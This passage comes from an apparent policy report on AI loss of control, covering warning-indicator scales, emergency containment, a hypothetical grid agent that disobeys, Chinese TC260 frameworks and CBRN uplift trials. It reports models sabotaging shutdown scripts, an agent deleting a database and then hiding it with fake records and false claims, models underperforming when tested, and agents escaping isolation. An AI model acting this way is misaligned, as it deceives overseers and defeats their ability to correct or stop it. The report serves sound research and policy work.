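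- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or weak oversight
- deception
- self-preservation, including resistance to shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources such as data, tools or permissions
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment during use

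The US military definition of an indicator refers to an adversary's intention or capability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer instead to AI behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control. Removing the adversary lets them include drift, which need not involve intention, but it also allows some weak evidence to count as an indicator.

Their better examples include experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In its first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model. They also cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, and they classify these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. That is a stretch, since a model may write insecure code simply because it isn't very good at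 security.

The warning scale runs from Level 0, with no indications anywhere, to Level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies today, and their criteria make it hard to work out. One difficult case is the coding agent that deleted a company's database. They report that it also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely said that recovery was impossible. They connect this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming.

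The deleted database belongs at Level 2 if it is treated as an isolated incident in real use. But it also seems to meet every Level 4 criterion except widespread incidents, since it involved three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. If Level 4 requires all of the criteria, the incident stays at Level 2, but if any one is enough, it counts as severe. People can't coordinate their responses around a scale that allows both readings.

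It is also unclear how well the indicators predict loss of control. Cold War analysts had never seen a nuclear war begin, but they had seen conventional ones. Nobody has watched a catastrophic loss of control of AI develop from start to finish, so nobody knows which signs would come first or how often they would be false alarms. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a lack of warning signs is not very reassuring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the danger may develop in a way they haven't foreseen, and that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.

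They expect developers, companies that use AI, and policymakers to act on the warnings, but leave specific countermeasures to later publications. Their indicators keep more of the classic account of wrong goals and resistance than the legal definitions do, but exclude artificial general intelligence and don't require a catastrophe. They also argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority, but this depends on how bad the worst case would be, which the indicators don't measure.

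### Emergency management

Gruetzemacher's plan is for managing incidents after prevention has failed. Gruetzemacher says it builds on the work of Stix and colleagues.

When recovery is costly but possible, the plan treats accidents and adversarial systems differently. In an accident, several AI systems might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, as in a stock-market flash crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. An adversarial system adapts to people's responses, so the authorities escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

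Containment measures come in three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 restricts data centres, networks or robots more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and could harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, authorities should use a class of measures once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measures would cause.

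To keep recovery possible, Gruetzemacher suggests that power systems should have a physical shutdown that people control and no cyberattack can bypass, and that a restart should need more than one person's authorisation. Stockpiles and backup supplies would also help, because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they expect the public to survive it.

In this approach, loss of control means that society cannot contain a system. Infrastructure operators and governments must act, up to the highest political level for Class 2. This approach keeps more of the original argument than the other three do, including a hostile machine, lasting loss of control and catastrophe. Gruetzemacher leaves out most of the explanation of how the machine acquired its goals, since an emergency planner doesn't need it.

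Gruetzemacher's plan covers evidence in much less detail and leaves detection and verification for later work. But officials have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose between a quick reset and a long shutdown.

### A power grid agent that stops accepting commands

Suppose a regional grid company uses an AI agent to allocate reserve power, a role that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes. Human operators monitor the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. On a cold evening, they order the agent to release some reserve power and then hand back control, but it does neither and nobody knows why.

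*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) notes that grid operators have standard procedures for natural disasters, cascading failures and cyberattacks. A loss-of-control incident could look like a technical fault or an attack at first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, warns that people who are nominally in charge may not have effective control during an incident, partly because AI can act faster than they can check its decisions.

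Each approach leads to a different first question and a different response.

| Approach | First question | That evening | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Where did the control loop fail? | Check that the command arrived and the readings are correct; return the grid to safe limits by another route | Add an independent means of control; audit staffing and procedures |
| Cybernetics | Can the company still supply power? | Run the grid by hand or with other systems | Keep staff in practice; reduce the agent's responsibilities |
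| Intelligence warning | Is this happening elsewhere? | Save the logs; alert the developer and other grid companies | Record any indicators and reassess the warning level |
| Emergency management | Has the agent spread, and is it hostile? | Isolate it; restrict wider networks only if it has spread | Confirm that the threat is gone before reconnecting; strengthen backup supplies |

A sensible company would do several of these things at once, but some of the advice conflicts. For example, if the agent refused because releasing the reserve would have caused a blackout, the engineer's checks might reveal that the operators were wrong, but an automatic circuit breaker would disconnect the agent before anyone found out.

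Restarting the agent is also a gamble. If it merely has a fault, keeping it offline for a week is expensive and achieves little. If it is hostile, a quick restart gives it another chance to do harm, perhaps with better knowledge of how the operators respond.

Chin and colleagues' approach could make the incident seem minor. If staff can balance the grid by hand, the company has lost control of a tool but not of the electricity supply. If nobody remembers how, the company was vulnerable long before the agent disobeyed, and this would have stayed hidden if the agent had always obeyed.

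The drawback of Class 2 containment here is that the emergency manager would cut off the electricity the grid company is trying to protect. By Gruetzemacher's rule, this makes sense only if the agent threatens something at least as bad as a widespread blackout, for instance because it has copied itself into other critical systems.

### Has the concept become too tame?

One could object that a hazard table or a colour-coded scale makes an unprecedented risk look like an ordinary safety problem. The original argument concerned a machine that could defeat any attempt to control it. Gruetzemacher attributes the lack of earlier work on incident management to the assumption, made for example in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a loss of control would be unmanageable. If that assumption is right, emergency plans offer false comfort. They might also weaken the case for slowing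 AI development, especially since Gruetzemacher presents resilience as the politically easier option.

The works give this objection some support. Barrett and colleagues leave AI at or above human level as an open question, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues exclude general intelligence, and Chin and colleagues concentrate on recoverable losses. So three of the four set aside the case that made the argument so alarming. This fits Acharya's theory of localisation fairly well, because each approach kept the parts of the concept that its existing procedures could handle.

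Many useful measures don't depend on settling the argument about superintelligence. A physical disconnect switch can stop a faulty or hostile agent, provided the agent can't prevent people from reaching the switch. Safety engineering also draws attention to human failures that the original argument largely ignored. Barrett and colleagues point out that hazard analysis could show designers that a proposed system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it.

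The objection seems stronger against the broad definitions than against the practical measures. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. An official who has read a hundred reports of "loss of control" about insecure code and poor customer service may be slow to react to one about a system that nobody can shut down. The practical measures also have limits, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that AI may act too fast for people to contain it after a warning. The grid company should probably install the disconnect switch either way, but it would still have to decide whether to give the job to a more capable agent.

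## Loss of control in Chinese standards and policy

TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024 and has rewritten the passages on loss of control each time. English readers can easily miss these changes, because translators sometimes use one English phrase for two Chinese ones, or several English phrases for one Chinese phrase.

### Shikong and anquan

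*Shikong* (失控) combines the characters for "lose" and "control". The military lawyer Li Qiang wrote the entry on it in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS), and found no established definition of the word as applied to AI in Chinese writing. In everyday use, it can mean that a person or machine stops behaving according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage something.

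The English phrase fits the second side better, because it implies that somebody had control and lost it. In Chinese, a car or a robot can *shikong* without the sentence mentioning a driver or operator.

Under Li's proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. An agent that deleted a database against its user's wishes would qualify even if the user could stop it at once, so the definition is about as broad as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's.

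Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays or arms the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. The "effective control" test would be very strict for AI, since hardly anyone orders each step an agent takes.

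Three phrases from Framework 2.0 illustrate the trouble with translation.

| Chinese phrase | What it describes | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 脱离人类控制 | AI breaks away from human control | "loss of human control" |
| 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 | *Shikong* that threatens human survival and development | "uncontrolled risks"; "runaway risks"; "loss-of-control risks" |
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Weapons knowledge reaches terrorists | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" |

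A Chinese keyword search for *shikong* ("loss of control") would miss TC260's most dramatic scenario, in which AI competes with people for control, because the description doesn't use the word. The search would find the passage about terrorists learning about weapons, although the AI in that case does only what its user asks. The sentence about human survival appears in three different English versions, in the text that Tsinghua CISS quotes, in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), and in The Straits Times.

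Translators have also changed how certain the drafters sound. The official English version of Framework 1.0 uses the phrase "there is a risk" that AI will try to seize control, while The Straits Times wrote that this "could not be ruled out". The newspaper's wording is more tentative and matches the Chinese text of Framework 2.0.

*Anquan* (安全) causes a different problem because it means both safety (roughly, protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). TC260 translates it as "Cybersecurity" in its own name and as "Safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework's English text switches between "safety" and "security", and one heading uses both. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

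The framework has elements of both alignment research and network defence, but "Safety" in its title makes it look closer to alignment research, while "Security" would make it look like a manual for network defence. Translating from English into Chinese can also obscure the difference. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and a translator who uses *anquan* for both words would lose the change. Similarly, a Chinese diplomat who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* hasn't ruled out discussing hacking, export controls or political content.

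### The three frameworks compared

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place among the risks | Last of the ethical risks of using AI | Derivative risks, a new class for effects on society | Breaking away from human control is still a derivative risk; deception and refusal to obey are inherent risks of models |
| Timing | Future | Future, after a sudden "leap" | Some behaviour already observed |
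| Explanation | AI becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same | Models break rules to complete their tasks |
| Principle on preventing it | None | Yes | Yes, rewritten around agents |

TC260's 2024 framework lists loss of control after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Western researchers might find this placement odd, since the AI ethics community is usually the one complaining about the attention loss of control gets. The framework covers the scenario in one sentence, in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to seize control from people. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", which seems generous where loss of control is concerned.

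The official English version of 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a much more ordinary sense. A passage on finance, energy and transport lists it with degraded performance and interruptions as a result of misuse or attack.

Framework 2.0 keeps all five features of the scenario and adds a sixth, the sudden leap in intelligence. Under feature coding, the share kept is 100% and the share added is 17%. The drafters probably added the leap to explain how the scenario might happen, although read strictly it excludes AI systems that become dangerous gradually. The scenario is now grouped with different risks. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the new derivative class as covering job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education.

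The biggest change came in September 2026, when TC260 added behaviour that deviates from expectations to its list of the inherent risks of models. To complete a task, a model may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse its user's instructions.

A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Besides the models that disabled their shutdown scripts, it describes some that detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up their actions, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 doesn't name any models, but the last example resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, investigated that intrusion.

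The new passage explains the behaviour by the model's task and does not require self-awareness. A later passage on cyberattacks describes an agent with a legitimate goal that forms the intention to attack a system on its own. This account is much closer to Russell's coffee-fetching robot than to a machine that becomes self-aware and wants power. It is also easier to test, because a laboratory can check whether a model tampers with a script, while nobody knows how to check a model for self-awareness in the sense of 1.0.

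*Shikong* doesn't appear in either the list entry or the box. TC260 instead describes a challenge to people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and to the effectiveness of safety tests. Anyone counting keywords would therefore miss the part of 3.0 that Western safety researchers would find most familiar.

The preface to 3.0 describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI. TC260 says the resulting acceleration is already visible, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and manage it. I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965 about a single ultraintelligent machine. TC260 is worried about the technology as a whole, which could advance too fast for a government to manage even if every model followed its instructions.

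The statement of aims that precedes the principles also changed. In TC260's first version, it included safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". By version 3.0, the statement no longer included that clause but had one about researching consensus rules for catastrophic AI risks. TC260 doesn't define "catastrophic" there, so it is hard to hold anyone to this commitment. The first principle of version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development to the risks that call for timely action, alongside threats to national security, the public interest and people's rights.

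### The principle and the countermeasures

Framework 2.0 introduced a fifth principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". As quoted by Tsinghua CISS, the principle calls for basic rules on technical protection, value alignment and cooperation. It also calls for strict prevention of *shikong* that threatens human survival, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. In an official commentary that Jiang reports, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

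A year later, TC260's third framework keeps the principle's heading and its demand for permanent human control but changes most of the rest. The principle now starts with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings, an emergency-response system and measures against misuse. It no longer mentions value alignment or human survival, and the measures that replaced them are all ones a regulator can organise.

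The early countermeasures didn't match the danger very well. TC260's first framework lists only one technical countermeasure for an AI that might seize control from humanity, which is emergency management and control for AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. This wouldn't cover a model that escaped from a company's laboratory. The framework also lists governance measures, such as training specialists and international cooperation, but these are the same for every risk in using AI. The 2024 guidelines included a more useful measure, that organisations in key sectors should keep the ability to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Chin and colleagues later gave similar advice.

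The second framework was more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and its new appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Developers are to test their models regularly for a potential loss of control.

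These measures work only if the AI system doesn't interfere with them. A one-click control is of little use against a model that disables its own shutdown script, a behaviour TC260 itself described a year later. Reserving the final decision for humans may also fail, because someone who must approve thousands of an agent's actions a day will probably stop reading them.

Evaluation has a similar problem. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on how version 3.0 of the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li also said the tests should change as the technology does. Changing the tests stops developers from training a model to pass one fixed test, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could still behave well only during the test.

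All three versions cover emergency response. In 2024, TC260 asked for plans and drills for AI incidents in general. The 2025 text quoted by Tsinghua CISS calls for preventing "the occurrence and escalation of incidents where AI loses control", and the 2026 principle includes emergency response among the systems China should build. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies also issued guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Rules about recovery, like the American incident laws, presuppose that people survive the loss of control.

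### From documents to tests

Agents may have moved up the agenda because of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. AI Safety in China describes warnings about it from the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security. The emergency team was concerned about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plugins and misread requests. The state security ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on one social network. By September, an official writing about agents getting out of control could draw on months of complaints about a real product.

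TC260 set up a working group for AI safety in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency team, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. In April the committee published six priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China. They include agent safety and guardrails, but loss of control isn't a separate item.

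CAICT's safety benchmark has covered loss of control unevenly. According to ChinAI, the first edition, in April 2024, had categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The May 2025 update reported results only for hallucination, where a model makes things up. CAICT's later report on AI safety governance covers "unknown risks" such as failures of value alignment, but the part Ding translated mentions the benchmark only for its finding that all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

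In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark again, adding a part on frontier safety that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China points out that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of the new categories. The first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices, and many of these agents did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. Adding "loss of control" to a benchmark's outline takes much less work than measuring it, so the outline is weak evidence that anyone in China has adopted the concept in practice.

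Two groups of legal scholars have developed the idea further in drafts. The model AI law from a group centred on the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require monitoring and emergency response for catastrophic crises that start with a technical loss of control. The other group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that AI risks are shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". China has no comprehensive AI law, and nobody knows whether these drafts will influence one.

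### Two official essays

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework. He warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. This worry is about AI that someone else controls, since a security minister would find a perfectly obedient model used by American intelligence at least as alarming as one that had escaped.

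In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance that was much closer to the ideas of Good and Bostrom. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay creates no duties, but it makes it harder to dismiss the sentences in TC260's frameworks as the personal views of a few technical experts.

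### Borrowing, domestic tradition or diplomacy

Chinese drafters may have taken the concept of loss of control from the international debate, developed it from a domestic tradition of keeping technology controllable by the state, or included it mainly for foreign readers.

The 2024 scenario was most likely borrowed. Its AI system gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, much like the one Western writers had described since Bostrom, and a cybersecurity committee would be unlikely to come up with power-seeking on its own. The immediate source could still be Chinese, since CAICT was already using "appeal for power" as a test category five months earlier. The scenario's inclusion of self-awareness is harder to trace. Bostrom's argument doesn't need it and none of the seven definitions compared earlier includes it, so the drafters may have had other sources too, perhaps popular ones.

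CAICT says in the preface to its 2024 report on AI risk governance that the report draws widely on international experience, and ChinAI found that the 2025 report cites Stanford's AI Index and a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks. *AI Policy in China*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes official study materials from a 2024 Party meeting that refer favourably to EU AI legislation and the safety summits. None of this shows where TC260 got its scenario. The cybersecurity scholar Hong Yanqing told readers that Framework 2.0 aligned China with international norms, but the example Jiang reports is the labelling of AI-generated content.

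The case for a domestic origin is stronger for the principle that humans should keep control of AI. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, published two years before the Bletchley summit, already required that AI always remain under human control and gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time. In October 2023, about two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to become safer and more controllable, in a passage that CAICT quotes. In July 2026, Xi said at a conference that AI should "always remain under human control", a phrase the norms had used nearly five years earlier.

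The phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) has an even longer history. Xinhua lists it as a guiding principle of Framework 3.0, where English readers would expect the translation "safe and controllable". In the 2010s, Chinese officials used the same phrase for computer equipment that banks and government offices could trust, and translators usually rendered it as "secure and controllable". A drafter with that background would naturally consider both whether a technology is under control and who controls it.

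The Party's habit of planning for the worst case also appears in Chinese writing on AI risk. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu of the Central Party School applies "bottom-line thinking" to a possible AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. TC260 also refers to a safety bottom line. This vocabulary is too common in Chinese official writing to be evidence of a link between the two texts, but it does suggest that existential risk fit into a way of thinking that officials already used.

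Sheehan and Singer think that the second version of the framework was meant mainly for readers in China. China released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had led to standards within months. Ten days after releasing the second, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard based on it. A text meant to win over foreign governments would probably also leave out the complaint about countries that maliciously cut off AI supplies. The official English translations of all three versions give some support to reading the frameworks as diplomacy, as does TC260's call for an international consensus in the latest text's principle on loss of control.

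The frameworks seem to combine a borrowed scenario with domestic principles and procedures, much as Acharya's theory of localisation would predict. The theory fits less well with TC260's decision to keep the scenario of AI breaking away from human control in three successive versions, although its cybersecurity procedures were never designed for such a case. Haas's theory of how groups of experts influence policy could explain this, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied both a commentator on the second framework and the chair of the new working group. TC260 might also have kept the scenario because keeping one sentence takes no effort.

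### Additions and omissions

Western readers first notice the addition of political control. Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. They note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. However, human control and Party control can require different things. For example, a chatbot that truthfully answers a forbidden question at its user's request is under human control in the Western sense, but a censor would not consider it under control.

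Dependence on foreign suppliers raises a related concern in these documents, that of losing control of AI to a foreign company or government rather than to a machine, though the drafters don't call this *shikong*. TC260 warned in 2024 that certain countries could cut off chips, software and tools, and the 2026 list adds services. TC260 also complains that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, so outsiders can't easily audit them and users can't adjust them.

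3.0 has a separate section on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with a physical body. In it, TC260 covers factory equipment, surgery and traffic, and warns that a single out-of-control robot could set off failures throughout a group. TC260 describes that robot's behaviour as *shikong*, the same word that appears in the principle about keeping all AI under human control. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily that agents and robots are getting new attention because what they do in virtual space now has effects in the real world. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court makes liability for software depend on the provider's fault but applies a harsher standard to embodied AI.

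TC260's frameworks put much less emphasis on permanence than Bostrom or the *International AI Safety Report* do. The scenario in the first two frameworks ends with AI attempting to take control, and neither framework says whether people could take it back. TC260 also keeps gradual disempowerment separate from loss of control. Framework 2.0 warns that labour is losing its value as a factor of production and that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity to learn and create, but it treats these as problems of employment and education. Kulveit and colleagues think people might lose control in roughly this way, without any machine rebelling.

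The idea that developers might have to slow down is even less prominent. According to Channel NewsAsia's edition of the Reuters report, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, and the state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's call for a slower pace as a "Cold War" tactic. TC260 asks in its preface whether AI will develop faster than people can manage, but on the next page it makes promoting AI development the first priority.

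## CBRN uplift: how it is measured and how the category changes

The term "CBRN uplift" combines an old list of weapon types and a comparison between people who have a tool and people who don't. The list and the comparison came from different professions, and later documents sometimes use only one of them.

### Where the two halves come from

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects. During the Cold War, armies mostly prepared for attacks by other states and used the label NBC, for nuclear, biological and chemical. The R in CBRN, for radiological, became common once governments started to worry about terrorists, who might scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. After the attacks of September 2001, homeland-security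 agencies, fire services and hospitals planned for all four threats together, since each may require detectors, protective clothing and decontamination.

Grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together makes sense for an emergency planner, but the weapons differ in how hard they are to make and how many people they could kill. A dirty bomb might contaminate a few streets, while a contagious virus could spread around the world.

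Arms control has never treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons equally. Separate treaties cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the main elements of a treaty on radiological weapons in 1979, but states never concluded one. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery away from terrorists, but it does not list radiological weapons. A non-proliferation official may therefore associate the category with missiles rather than the radioactive material that a homeland-security official would have in mind.

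The concept of uplift comes from controlled experiments. A medical trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and marketing analysts use "uplift" for the extra sales that an advertisement causes. In AI research, the treatment is access to a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines CBRN uplift "relative to public tools alone". By this definition, a model that recites an encyclopaedia article on nerve agents gives its user knowledge but hardly any uplift, because the user could have read the article.

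### Measuring the difference

If p₀ is the success rate with the internet alone and p₁ is the success rate with the internet plus an AI model, there are two simple measures:

- absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀
- relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀

If the success rate rises from 2% to 5%, the absolute uplift is three percentage points and the relative uplift is a factor of 2.5. Out of 1,000 people who try, 50 succeed instead of 20. Both descriptions are correct, but the same change sounds negligible in absolute terms and alarming in relative terms.

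Some researchers report a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 43% | 3 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 75% | 45 points | 2.5 | 7.0 |

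An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times the rate. If half had succeeded, about 82% would have succeeded with AI, which is less than twice the rate.

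The uplift formulas are easy to apply, but researchers must first choose what to compare the model with, who will use it and what counts as success. Any of these choices can reverse the result.

Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose that 2% of people succeed with the internet, 4% with last year's best model and 5% with a new one. The new model multiplies the success rate by 2.5 compared with the internet, but by only 1.25 compared with last year's model. A company deciding whether a release would add to the danger has some reason to prefer the second figure, since a determined person could use the older model. But if each of five generations multiplies the rate by 1.25, the rate roughly triples without any single comparison showing a large increase. Some developers therefore fix the baseline in the past. Anthropic compares its models with tools available in 2023, and OpenAI uses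 tools available in 2021.

The choice of user matters because a model can't add much to what someone already knows, and can't help someone who doesn't know what to ask. A beginner might gain nothing from a correct answer that a biology student could use. A specialist might need help with only one step, but that step could be what had stopped them.

Answering questions about viruses, writing a plan and doing laboratory work are different tasks. Someone can triple their score on the questions without making any progress in the laboratory.

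### The first trials

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first controlled trials, using models available in the summer of 2023. It assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference in viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64); chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. The models had their normal safeguards, and teams sometimes ran into refusals, so the trial tested the products people could buy, which may be less helpful than the same models without safeguards.

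OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these increases was statistically significant, but the experts gained more than the students on both measures, which raises doubts about the field's focus on novices.

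Meta ran a similar trial for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Meta gave the teams using the model web search, code tools and a library of several hundred relevant papers, and still found no significant uplift.

These trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but they made an internet-only control group the usual comparison. Their null results soon appeared in government guidance.

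### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of security and misuse protections it had not used before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes one of the tests behind that decision, an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

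| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

These percentages are rubric scores, not success rates. Nobody produced a workable plan, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. An uplift of 2.53 times means that the plans scored about two and a half times as high, not that two and a half times as many people could have acquired a weapon.

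Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 times to rule out the need for stricter protections. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

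If the upper line applied to these scores, it was also impossible to cross, because with a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 0.75. The lower line could be reached with a score of 70%, so the company could still have learned from the trial that a model was no longer clearly safe. But with so few participants, the ratio was very uncertain. It could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 if both averages were at the edges of their stated margins.

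Few companies had published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial. That count must exclude older models, since OpenAI and Meta had published their trials the year before.

### The trials of 2026

The first large trial in a real laboratory gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic code. They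 used harmless materials, and staff gave them no scientific help. The people judging the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a ratio of 0.79, but nine successes in total are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI preventing about three quarters of successes or more than doubling them.

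Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more of its participants got that far. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these users and these AI models.

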